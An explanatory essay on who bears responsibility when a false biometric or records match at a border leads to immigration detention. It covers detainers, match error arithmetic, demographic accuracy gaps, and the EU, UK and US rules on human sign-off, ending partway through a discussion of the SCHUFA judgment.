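# Who is responsible when a wrong identity match at the border leads to detention: the human final decision as a liability safeguard

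## How a computer match can put someone in immigration detention

Border and immigration agencies use software to compare faces, fingerprints and names with government records. They usually describe the result as advice and leave an officer to decide whether to stop, arrest or detain the person. Sometimes the software returns somebody else's record, the officer accepts it, and a person the agency had no reason to hold is detained. Each party can then give a reason why it was not responsible. The officer can say that the system matched the person to a record, while the agency and the software company can say that the software only makes suggestions and the officer decided. The owner of the database can say that it only stored what others sent in, and the jail can say that it held the person because a federal agency asked it to. All of these reasons can be true at once. It remains unclear whether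 the officer's decision protects the person matched or mostly determines who gets the blame.

WSB-TV's *US citizen detained by ICE at Atlanta Airport as he boarded flight* (2026) reports that three agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) handcuffed a man on the jet bridge as he left for a work trip. He had already passed the identity check and facial recognition at security. By his account, he spent about five minutes in handcuffs before the agents found his Georgia ID and showed him a picture of the man they wanted, an Englishman with the same name and birthday. ICE said that it acts on "investigative leads and available identifying information" and that its officers had promptly released him. Delta, whose agent had asked him to board last, said its employees have no control over law enforcement decisions. The agents checked who he was only after handcuffing him, and the check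 might well have taken longer if the two men had looked alike.

### Decision support and the sign-off

A decision-support system is software that produces a match, an alert or a score to inform, but not replace, an official's decision. The human final decision, or sign-off, is the official's act of accepting or rejecting that output and taking the step that has legal effect, such as an arrest. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without an official's judgement. Airport passport gates can involve either process. If the gate opens, the traveller enters with little or no involvement from an officer, but if it stays shut, the traveller goes to a desk, where a person takes over.

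When an agency calls a tool decision support, it is describing how it means its officers to use the tool, which may differ a good deal from how much deciding they do. When the UK Home Office's cameras pick someone out of a crowd, an officer on the spot is meant to assess the alert and decide whether to engage further with the person, a step the *IE Facial Recognition Policy* calls "adjudication". Under the policy, that officer can look at the face and walk away. In 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) launched a phone app for local police who do immigration work. An officer who scans a face with it is told either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which logs changes in US policy. Both tools count as decision support, but an officer who receives only an instruction has very little to assess.

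Responsibility is also different from liability. People are responsible for a harm if they ought to have prevented it, and liable if they must pay for it or answer for it in law. Suppose a clerk files one man's fingerprints under another man's name, and ten years later an officer relies on the file and arrests the wrong man. The clerk bears much of the responsibility, but a court may never learn who the clerk was. The officer did less wrong but is far easier to find and sue. Where the law grants immunity, which bars lawsuits against an official or a state for an act that would otherwise be a wrong, there may be nobody liable for a harm that several people could have prevented.

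### From a record to a cell

The process starts with a record, often made years before the stop. A visa officer, a police booking clerk or an immigration agent enters a name, a photograph or a set of fingerprints, and other agencies may later use the entry. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from a lawsuit in Maine show data on ICE's subjects feeding into CBP's border screening (Palantir is a software company that supplies ICE). A CBP officer who sees an entry at a border post presumably knows much less about why it was made than the person who wrote it, and has little means of telling whether it was made carefully.

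Next, someone runs a search, or a machine runs it unprompted. Agencies do this with several kinds of system:

- Passport gates compare a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport.
- Phone apps let an agent photograph a person in the street and search for the face. The version for local police working on ICE's behalf runs against more than 250 million government records, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).
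- Live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, a set of records of wanted people. British immigration officials planned a trial of them at Holyhead port in February 2026, as the Home Office's *Live facial recognition in Immigration Enforcement* (2025) records.
- Fingerprint searches begin when a local jail books someone. The prints go automatically to the FBI, which shares them with ICE, as LegalFix's *What is an immigration detainer?* describes.
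- Shared European databases, such as the Schengen Information System, show border guards in one country an alert that another country entered.

The search returns a candidate, a record that may belong to the person, if its similarity score reaches a minimum called the threshold. Someone at the agency or the supplier chose that threshold beforehand, and the officer who reads the result may not know how strict it is. A candidate can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the threshold. For example, the fingerprints may be correctly matched to a file that has another person's name on it.

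An officer then accepts or rejects the candidate. An officer in the street can at least compare the record with the person, ask questions and look at documents. How much weight the match should carry at that point is disputed. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both ICE and CBP, has a policy against treating a face match as definitive identification when officers detain someone, according to Tech Policy Press' *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All in Danger*. The commentary argues that ICE officials are either violating this policy or following looser, unpublished rules.

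For people already in a local jail, the officer who accepts the match may be hundreds of miles away. ICE usually issues a detainer, which asks the jail to hold someone past their release so that ICE can take them. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *Annotated Immigration Detainer (I-247A)*, published with a guide for lawyers, reports that a single ICE office in southern California issues most US detainers. During a twelve-hour overnight shift, which starts at 6 p.m. in most places, that office handles all detainers for 40 states and parts of others. A federal court listed ten databases that ICE searches in this process, so the officer who signs may have checked many records but cannot see the prisoner in person. The guide also cites a 2018 estimate that about 70% of ICE arrests came through detainers. Enforcement has changed a lot since then, so the share today may be quite different.

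The paper that reaches the jail is short. On the form, DHS's *Immigration Detainer* (2017), an immigration officer ticks one or more of four grounds for believing that the person is removable, that is, open to deportation:

1. Removal proceedings against the person are under way.
2. The person already has a final removal order.
3. "Biometric confirmation" of identity, together with a check of federal databases, indicates that the person has no immigration status or is removable anyway.
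4. The person's own statements to an immigration officer, or other reliable evidence, indicate the same.

The officer then signs the form, and the jailer sees a name, a date of birth, a tick and a signature. The form has no space for the photographs, the prints or the score, so the jailer cannot use it to check the match. The jailer can refuse the detainer. ICE's public guide, *Immigration Detainers*, describes detainers as "only requests" that impose no obligation, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the jail "shall maintain custody" once DHS issues one. The form allows 48 hours, while the regulation allows 48 hours excluding weekends and holidays. For someone due for release at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the limit falls on Sunday evening under the form and Tuesday evening under the regulation.

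A detainer takes effect only when the jail serves it on the prisoner, so the only person who knows for certain that the record belongs to someone else is the last to see it. The detainer gives ICE's own telephone number for prisoners who think ICE made a mistake or who are US citizens. ILRC adds that there is no clear process for contesting what the detainer alleges.

Whether anyone independent reviews a detainer depends on which ground the officer ticked. In 2020, in a class action called *Gonzalez v. ICE*, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a neutral review of ICE's probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest. A settlement took effect in March 2025. At first ICE set up no such review, so in the cases the settlement covered it could only ask jails to tell it when a prisoner was leaving. ICE says a neutral reviewer now checks detainers from its southern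 California offices, generally within 48 hours of issue. But neither the settlement nor the review covers detainers based on a removal order or pending proceedings. This exception makes sense if the order really is the prisoner's, since the government has already opened a case against that person, but much less sense if the match is false. If a search wrongly links a prisoner to someone else's removal order, the officer ticks the box for removal orders, and the case skips the reviewer who might have noticed the mistake.

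### Why civil detention has fewer checks

US law treats most immigration detention as civil. Its official purpose is to hold people while the government decides whether to deport them, or until it deports them, rather than to punish them. Civil detention may feel much like criminal detention to the person held, but it lacks several of the points at which an outsider would review a criminal case.

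The first of these is the warrant, which an immigration official issues without review by a judge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Arrests in the Interior of the United States* (2025). The official must have probable cause to believe that the person named is removable. Officers can also arrest someone without a warrant if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and likely to escape before they could get one. DHS regulations require officers to arrange a prompt appearance before a federal magistrate or judge when they arrest someone for a crime, but not when they make a civil immigration arrest. An ICE memo of May 2025 expanded the use of these warrants. PBS's *Immigration officers claim sweeping power to enter homes without a judge's warrant* quotes DHS lawyers' view that an official's warrant is enough to arrest people at home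 if they have a final removal order. Some lower courts have ruled that agents who forced their way into homes without a judge's warrant violated the Constitution.

The first review after an arrest takes place inside the agency. If officers acted without a warrant, DHS must generally decide within 48 hours whether to keep the person in custody, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law of Immigration Detention* (2021). The detained person could then usually ask for a bond hearing before an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department. A bond hearing concerns danger and flight risk and is not really an identity check, but it lets the person speak to someone outside DHS. Since July 2025, the government has refused such hearings to almost everyone it detains inside the country without legal status. Nine federal appeals courts have ruled against this policy and two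 have accepted it, and on 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide the issue, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026). People refused a hearing can still seek habeas corpus by suing in federal court to argue that their detention is unlawful, but most people would struggle to do this from a cell without a lawyer.

Many people in immigration detention have no lawyer. The constitutional right to an appointed lawyer covers only criminal prosecutions, so people in immigration court must pay for one or find one who works for free. *Access to Counsel in Immigration Court, Revisited* (Eagly, Shafer and Moulton, 2025) reports, from government court data, that 31% of people whose cases ended while they were detained between 2013 and 2024 had a lawyer, compared with 57% of those who were not detained. Many detention centres are far from any legal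 services, and some restrict telephone calls and visits. Among all people with lawyers, detained or not, 64% avoided deportation. This doesn't prove that the lawyers made the difference, since people with strong cases may find one more easily. But in a case of mistaken identity, somebody has to obtain the birth certificate or the old fingerprint card, which is very hard to do from detention.

Officials can start immigration detention in Europe as well. In Britain the Home Office authorises it, and the detained person can apply to a tribunal for bail. The EU's Return Directive lets member states allow administrative authorities to order detention, but a court must then be able to review the order quickly.

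Criminal courts can miss a wrong match too. A Tennessee woman is suing after a false facial recognition match led to six months in jail (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it. But a criminal defendant at least gets a judge and a lawyer without having to know how to ask for them. In immigration detention, for days or weeks, the officer who accepts the match may be the only person to consider whether it is right, so a careless check there does more harm.

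Nobody knows how often such checks fail in the United States. The government does not track how many citizens its immigration officers detain. ProPublica's *More Than 500 U.S. Citizens Have Been Detained* provides an independent count, but it includes citizens held for any reason and excludes foreigners whom officers mistook for another foreigner.

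## What an identity match shows, and three ways it can be wrong

An identity match shows that two photographs, or two sets of fingerprints, are similar enough to pass a threshold. An officer who detains someone on that basis also assumes that the details in the file belong to that person and that the immigration status it gives is current. The match and each of these assumptions can be wrong independently. A false match links a person to somebody else's record. A wrong record is the right person's file with another person's data in it. In a wrong inference, the file and its data belong to the person, but the immigration status is outdated or incomplete, so the officer draws the wrong conclusion. All three errors can lead to detention, but an officer would need different information to notice each one.

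### From a photograph to a candidate

Face recognition software finds the face in an image and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It then compares this template with one made from another photograph and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the record attached to the second photograph becomes a candidate. Immigration Enforcement (2026), the part of the Home Office that runs the port cameras, describes the same sequence for live video, in which the software repeats the comparison for each face that passes.

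A similarity score is easy to misread because it is not the probability of a match, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers send it. Developers also use different scales. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) gave several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match on its scale, while one from 2014 scored it at 0.56 and failed to match the photographs. An officer who saw only the two scores would probably think the 2014 algorithm had found the stronger match.

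A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses, where the software fails to recognise someone who is in the database. No setting removes both errors, so choosing a threshold partly means deciding how many innocent people an agency is willing to stop to find one person it is looking for. Immigration Enforcement uses a threshold of 0.64 for its port cameras.

### One record or millions

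A passport gate performs verification, which means it compares the traveller with one claimed identity. The software has only one chance to make a false match, and that mistake would usually let an impostor through rather than lead to an innocent traveller's detention. Identification starts without a claimed identity, so the software has to search the whole database and give a low score to every record that belongs to somebody else. A larger database is more likely to include someone who merely looks like the person being identified.

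NIST sets out the arithmetic for the simplest kind of search. Let FMR be the false match rate, the chance that the software matches two different people in one comparison, and let N be the number of records. If the person is not in the database, the search gives the right answer only if all N comparisons fail to match, which has a probability of (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of getting at least one false candidate is therefore:

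FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

FPIR stands for false positive identification rate. When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, FPIR is roughly N × FMR, so searching a database ten times as large returns a false candidate about ten times as often.

Apple gives a rate of one false match per million comparisons for unlocking a phone with a face, so a stranger who picks up the phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. If the agency's search had the same rate, almost every search of 200 million images would return false candidates above the threshold, about 200 on average. To get a false candidate in only one search out of 1,000, the agency would need a threshold strict enough to allow only one false match per 200 billion comparisons.

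This calculation assumes that the software makes 200 million separate comparisons, that they are independent, and that the same false match rate applies to all of them. Real searches depart from this in several ways:

- Some algorithms adjust their scores to the database or use an index instead of checking every record. For some of these, the rate of false positives stays roughly flat as the database grows.
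- Two people of different sex or regional origin are perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to match falsely than two people from the same group. A rate measured on similar people would therefore overstate the total for a mixed database.
- A database may hold several images of the same person, so 200 false candidates could be fewer than 200 people.

An agency with a database this large would presumably also choose a stricter threshold, and the example shows why it would need one. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that US immigration agents' face-scanning app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, six times as many as in the example. We can't tell from that total how many images a single search covers or what threshold applies, so we can't multiply it by one in a million to predict 1,200 false candidates per scan.

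Some searches have no threshold. Police investigators have traditionally used systems that return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar, however low their scores. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, all eight are wrong, and someone has to investigate further to clear them.

According to Grother, face search with a recent leading algorithm succeeds 100% of the time if the photograph is reasonably good and recent and the person is in the database, with caveats for twins and some other cases. But a person whom an agency mistakes for a wanted stranger is often not in the database being searched, and we can infer very little about the risk to everyone else from the success rate for people who are in it.

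### Why most alerts can be false

Immigration Enforcement caps false alerts at 1 for every 1,000 people who pass the camera. An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false, which also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. The cap therefore does not mean that an alert is 99.9% likely to be right. Almost nobody who passes a watchlist camera is in the database, whereas almost everyone the software searches for at an aircraft gate is.

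For an illustrative calculation, suppose that 5,474 people pass the camera and that one of them is wanted. Suppose also that the software recognises 90% of wanted people and that false alerts occur at exactly the capped rate. The expected numbers are then:

- True alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- False alerts: 5,473 × 0.001 = about 5.5
- Share of alerts that are right: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 5.5) = about 14%

An officer who acted on every alert would stop about six people by mistake for each wanted person. If nobody in the crowd were wanted, every alert would be false, no matter how accurate the software was.

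The figure of 5,474 comes from a trial at Holyhead, the Welsh port that receives ferries from Dublin. The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force* reports Home Office data on two three-day trials there in November 2025. In the first, the cameras scanned 2,038 faces and found no match. In the second, they scanned 5,474 faces and raised two alerts, one of which led to an arrest. At the capped rate, the two trials together should have produced seven or eight false alerts. They produced only two alerts of any kind, so the cameras very probably did better than the cap.

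Tests of the police system suggest a rate much lower than the cap. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the system in 2022 with volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. With a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. The false alert rate depended on the length of the list. The table repeats the calculation above with NPL's two rates and the other assumptions unchanged.

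| False alert rate | Basis | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Immigration Enforcement's cap | 5.5 | 14% |
| 1 in 6,000 | NPL test, watchlist of 10,000 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 1 in 60,000 | NPL test, watchlist of 1,000 | 0.09 | 91% |

The same software could therefore be right in half of its alerts or nine out of ten, depending on how many people the agency puts on the watchlist. Immigration Enforcement tells its staff that the number of people scanned greatly affects the number of false alerts, and that the size of the watchlist affects it "to a lesser extent". NPL's figures don't really support the second claim, since a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many false alerts. At 0.64, the threshold used at the ports, NPL found no false alerts. This is reassuring, but a stricter threshold generally misses more wanted people, and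 a rate of zero in one test doesn't mean the true rate is zero.

The second Holyhead trial produced two alerts and one arrest, which happens to resemble the middle row of the table. But two alerts are far too few to estimate a rate, and an alert that doesn't lead to an arrest isn't necessarily false.

### How accurate the software is now

The best algorithms are very accurate and still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier, reports that it came first in most of NIST's latest identification tests, including searches among 12 million identities. Its error rate in the test that matches visa and border photographs fell by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold that allowed a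 false candidate in 1 of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database.

Less prominent products also do reasonably well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on a verification algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350. It missed 1.08% of true pairs of border photographs at a rate of one false match per million comparisons. Fingerprint matching can do better. Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results* reports on a newcomer to a NIST test of a type of fingerprint capture common at borders. It missed only 0.01% of people while returning false positives in 1 of 1,000 searches.

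Face recognition algorithms have improved greatly since the last decade. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, a search often ranked the right record first, but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. In 2026, Grother showed that algorithms could use a full-profile photograph to find a portrait of the same person taken ten years earlier, in 2004, among 12 million other people. However, NIST tests the algorithms that developers submit, and an agency may be running a much older one. Grother lists outdated algorithms as a risk, and the failed Lennon match shows how much difference ten years can make.

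#### Differences by sex, age and origin

False matches vary much more between demographic groups than misses do. NIST finds more of them among women, people with Asian or African faces, the old and the very young, although some algorithms are exceptions. When one algorithm searched a set of border photographs, it returned a false candidate for about 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 East European men who were not in the set.

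Part of this roughly eightyfold gap comes from the make-up of the set. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 East European men, so each woman had about five and a half times as many chances as each man to match someone of her own group. If false matches rise in proportion to those chances, a roughly fifteenfold difference remains unexplained. NIST attributes such differences to developers not using diverse enough training photographs or not training their algorithms to equalise the rates.

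Verification results avoid the problem of unequal numbers, because each comparison involves only two photographs. In NIST's results for another algorithm, photographs of two different Nigerian women over 65 matched in about 1 of 72 comparisons. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 16,000. Both groups had the same threshold, which is usual in practice because systems generally can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. An agency that relies on its supplier's average false positive rate may stop far more people from some groups than it expects.

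Immigration Enforcement is less concerned about its own system, citing NPL's finding that false alerts showed no statistically significant imbalance between groups. But NPL also found that very few people set off a false alert, and so few errors provide little evidence about whether some groups are affected more than others. The finding is consistent with equal treatment, but also with a fairly large difference that the test was too small to detect.

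#### Poor photographs

Most of these results come from better photographs than an officer can take in the street. Bad lighting or a badly angled camera mainly causes misses, which would let a wanted person go, but some defects also cause false matches. Grother gives the example of a 32-by-24-pixel image that produced a high score against a different person. The UK's live cameras typically need 50 to 100 pixels between the eyes alone, so that image would be too small for them. Grother also shows that false matches become more common as faces turn away from the camera.

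Critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it doesn't hold images with every possible defect, but replies that large differences in false matches between groups appear even in well-lit portraits. It adds that poor photographs may widen or narrow these differences depending on the algorithm, though how much is still unknown. The published rates are therefore a weak guide when an agent uses a phone to scan a moving or reluctant person, and I expect the real rates to be worse.

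### What two photographs can reveal

An officer who compares the person's face with the photograph in the record can catch some false matches and a few wrong records, but cannot catch wrong inferences.

This check suits false matches best, because the two photographs show different people, but the comparison is still difficult. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives arise mainly because two faces have similar anatomy, even in images of perfect quality. The software has already picked the most similar face out of thousands or millions, so the officer's comparison is much harder than one between two random strangers. Better software may make the remaining false matches even harder to detect, because only very close lookalikes will pass a strict threshold. Photographs may be useless for telling apart identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population by Grother's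 figures. Fingerprints, scars or documents would help more.

Whether photographs reveal a wrong record depends on which part of the file is wrong. Suppose a clerk has entered another man's deportation order under a traveller's own photograph. The software correctly matches the traveller to the file, and the officer correctly concludes that the two photographs show the same man. The check then makes the officer more confident in a file that is wrong. If a fingerprint search instead leads to a file containing the other man's photograph, an officer who has that photograph could spot the mistake by looking at it.

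Filing errors occur in border data. In the border photographs that NIST used, 0.2% of people had photographs filed under different sexes. Some of these people may have changed the sex they report, and other cases may be typing errors. This check finds only entries that contradict each other, so it would miss a file that was wrong in the same way every time. Grother also found high scores between supposedly different people in a database of 12 million, and attributes some of them to the same person appearing under two identities. In those cases, the wrong label makes the test count a correct match as a false one.

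An officer cannot detect a wrong inference by comparing photographs. A woman may have become a citizen since an agency last updated her file, or a court may have cancelled a man's deportation order without anyone removing him from the watchlist. In both cases, the face, photograph and name belong to the same person, so even a perfect algorithm would raise the alert. Immigration Enforcement requires its watchlists to be current and its staff to take reasonable steps to ensure that each image identifies the right person. Whoever compiles the list is mainly responsible for those checks, before the cameras are switched on. To repeat them, an officer at the port needs up-to-date immigration records and time to read them while the person waits.

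## Why the law asks for a human decision

European laws restrict fully automated decisions about people. An agency can usually avoid these restrictions by having an officer accept or reject each match, even if the officer lacks the records or time to check it properly. How much the officer has to do depends on the rule. Under some rules, it may be enough that the officer could have overruled the software, but two judgments of the EU's highest court suggest that an officer who never does so may not count as making the decision.

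### How a match becomes an officer's decision

The legal mechanism works roughly like this:

1. A law restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and rest solely on automated processing.
2. The agency puts an officer between the software's output and the arrest.
3. The agency can now describe the software as decision support, since a person makes the decision.
4. The officer's act, rather than the match, becomes the step with legal effect.
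5. Anyone who challenges the detention has to challenge that act, so liability attaches to it first.

Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026) contains most of this reasoning. The officer who assesses an alert at a port must personally conclude that it is correct, using Home Office records as well as the photograph and considering whether conditions at the port could have affected the result. The agency concludes that the system is "not making any decision to engage with the public". This passage is in the section on equality law, where the agency says it is confident that the cameras will not lead to discrimination. The agency therefore also uses the officer's assessment to answer concerns about biased software.

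Arrest powers are another reason to involve an officer, besides data protection law. Britain's Immigration Act 1971 lets immigration officers arrest people they have reasonable grounds to suspect of certain offences. Software cannot hold that power, so an officer would have to make the arrest even if the law placed no limits on automated decisions.

### The European bans on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It treated the right as a ban, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The ban has three conditions:

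- There is a decision.
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing, including profiling".
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Detention clearly has legal effects, so a dispute about a false match would mostly concern the first two conditions.

The ban has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Only the last is likely to matter to someone at a border. A law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards. According to the CJEU, the person must at least be able to give their view, challenge the decision and have a human intervene. The authority must also minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. A decision based on biometric data, such as a face template used to identify someone, needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public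 interest.

Adding an officer can therefore take some rights away from the person matched. When a decision is automated, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An agency whose officer signs off each match can argue that it made no automated decision and so does not owe this information. The person loses little if the officer checks the match carefully, but may be worse off than with no officer at all if the officer merely confirms it. Without an officer, the agency would have to justify the automated decision and provide the safeguards.

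The Law Enforcement Directive applies when police and similar authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 requires member states to ban decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exceptions for consent or contracts. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin.

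Which law covers a border match depends on why the authority processes the data. A search for a suspected people smuggler would normally fall under the directive, while a search to decide whether to admit a traveller would normally fall under the GDPR. The traveller may have no way of knowing which it was. The difference usually matters little to the basic question, because both laws depend on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, and neither defines how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside that description.

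### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies many systems for identifying people at borders as high-risk and regulates them even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission gives the example of software that reads licence plates and flags a named traveller as a migration risk because their journey took unusually long. The alert remains a risk indicator about that person even if a human makes the final assessment. Describing a tool as "decision support" therefore reduces an agency's duties less under this law than it may under the GDPR.

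Article 14 sets out what human oversight requires. As the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows, suppliers must design and provide high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
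- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, which it mentions particularly in connection with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But it mostly concerns what the system allows an overseer to do. A supplier could provide clear scores, a warning about automation bias and a large reject button, and the officer might still accept every match. A separate article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the agency largely decides how much time they have.

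#### The two-person rule and its exception

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically from a distance. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule would cover a camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist, but not a passport gate, which verifies one claimed identity, and probably not a scanner on which a prisoner places their fingers.

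The European Commission's text also exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A border agency therefore can't waive the second check on its own; it needs a basis in law. But the exception covers the authorities most likely to detain someone after a wrong identification. The lawmakers' explanation for the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person.

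The same explanation makes the rule fairly easy to satisfy. The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. Recording both checks automatically in the system's log could be enough.

How much a second check adds depends on whether the two officers judge independently. Suppose each officer, working alone, would miss 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the second officer always agrees with the first, the pair will still miss 30%. The word "separately" is presumably there to prevent this, but no one can tell from a log with two confirmations whether the second officer examined the photographs or copied the first officer's answer.

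#### When these duties begin

None of these duties applies to border systems yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates depend on when a system enters use:

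| System | Date by which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New high-risk systems for biometrics, policing or border control | 2 December 2027 |
| Older systems whose design changes significantly after that date | From the change |
| Other older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of the large EU databases that enter service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

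The last row comes from *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and *Annex X* on the same site lists the databases, starting with the Schengen Information System. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give 31 December 2030 for older public-authority systems too, but the regulation, which is the binding text, sets 2 August 2030.

The grace period applies to a type and model rather than to each device, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before December 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A border agency could therefore install a newly bought system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, anyone the system wrongly matches would have to rely mainly on data protection law and the ordinary law of detention.

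### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a question the European laws leave open. The test applies to both general data processing and law enforcement. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an officer present or having someone press a button.

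The Act gives much less detail about what makes involvement meaningful. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision, and ministers can specify by regulation whether certain kinds of involvement count. The Act sets no minimum time per case or minimum rate of disagreement with the software. The reference to profiling may not help much with identity matches. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour, whereas a face match only suggests who the person is.

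The test matters particularly for biometric matches. The Act permits many automated decisions that the old rules restricted, as long as people can learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. But it keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification. If an officer signs off on a face match without meaningful involvement, the agency needs a legal basis for an automated decision. In law enforcement cases, an agency can sometimes withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation, but must then have a human reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

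Immigration Enforcement's officers would probably pass this test if they work as the agency describes, because they can reject an alert after checking it against other records. But the agency's legal document provides no evidence of how officers follow the procedure. The document also treats the port cameras as a law enforcement tool, while allowing officers to use a verified match for general immigration purposes in exceptional cases. A passenger's match could therefore move from one set of data protection rules to another.

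The government considers this area of law hard to follow. In its consultation *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office says a resident of Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and several local documents to understand why police can use live cameras on their high street. It proposes a dedicated law and a new oversight body that could set standards and investigate misuse. The law would cover Border Force, which runs passport control, when it carries out law enforcement. Since the proposal defines law enforcement in terms of crime and public security, the law might not cover people whom officials detain only to remove them from the country.

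### American rules for agencies

The United States has no general federal law against purely automated decisions. Instead, the White House budget office instructs agencies on using AI, currently through memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify whether or not a human oversees it.

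The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train their operators and ensure suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Having an officer make the final decision therefore doesn't release an agency from the other duties. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. But the memorandum is an instruction from one part of government to another, so a person whom ICE wrongly detains would struggle to enforce it in court.

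In September 2023, DHS adopted stricter rules for face recognition in Directive 026-11. The directive barred officers from using a face match as the sole basis for criminal or civil enforcement, and required a trained person to review potential matches before any such action. It therefore covered most immigration arrests, which are civil. The directive disappeared from the department's website in 2025, and it is unclear whether DHS formally withdrew it or what, if anything, replaced it. This may be partly why critics can't tell whether ICE officers are breaking the department's policy or following a different one.

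Even under the 2023 directive, an officer could add a weak piece of evidence to a match, such as a similar name, and argue that the match was no longer the "sole basis" for the arrest. The budget office's phrase, "a principal basis", is harder to avoid in this way and closer to the approach the CJEU took in SCHUFA.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and requested that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Face recognition suppliers and database owners can similarly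 argue that border officers make the actual decisions.

The CJEU rejected this argument in the circumstances of the case. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks drew "strongly" on the scores and that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision, even if the bank is involved afterwards.

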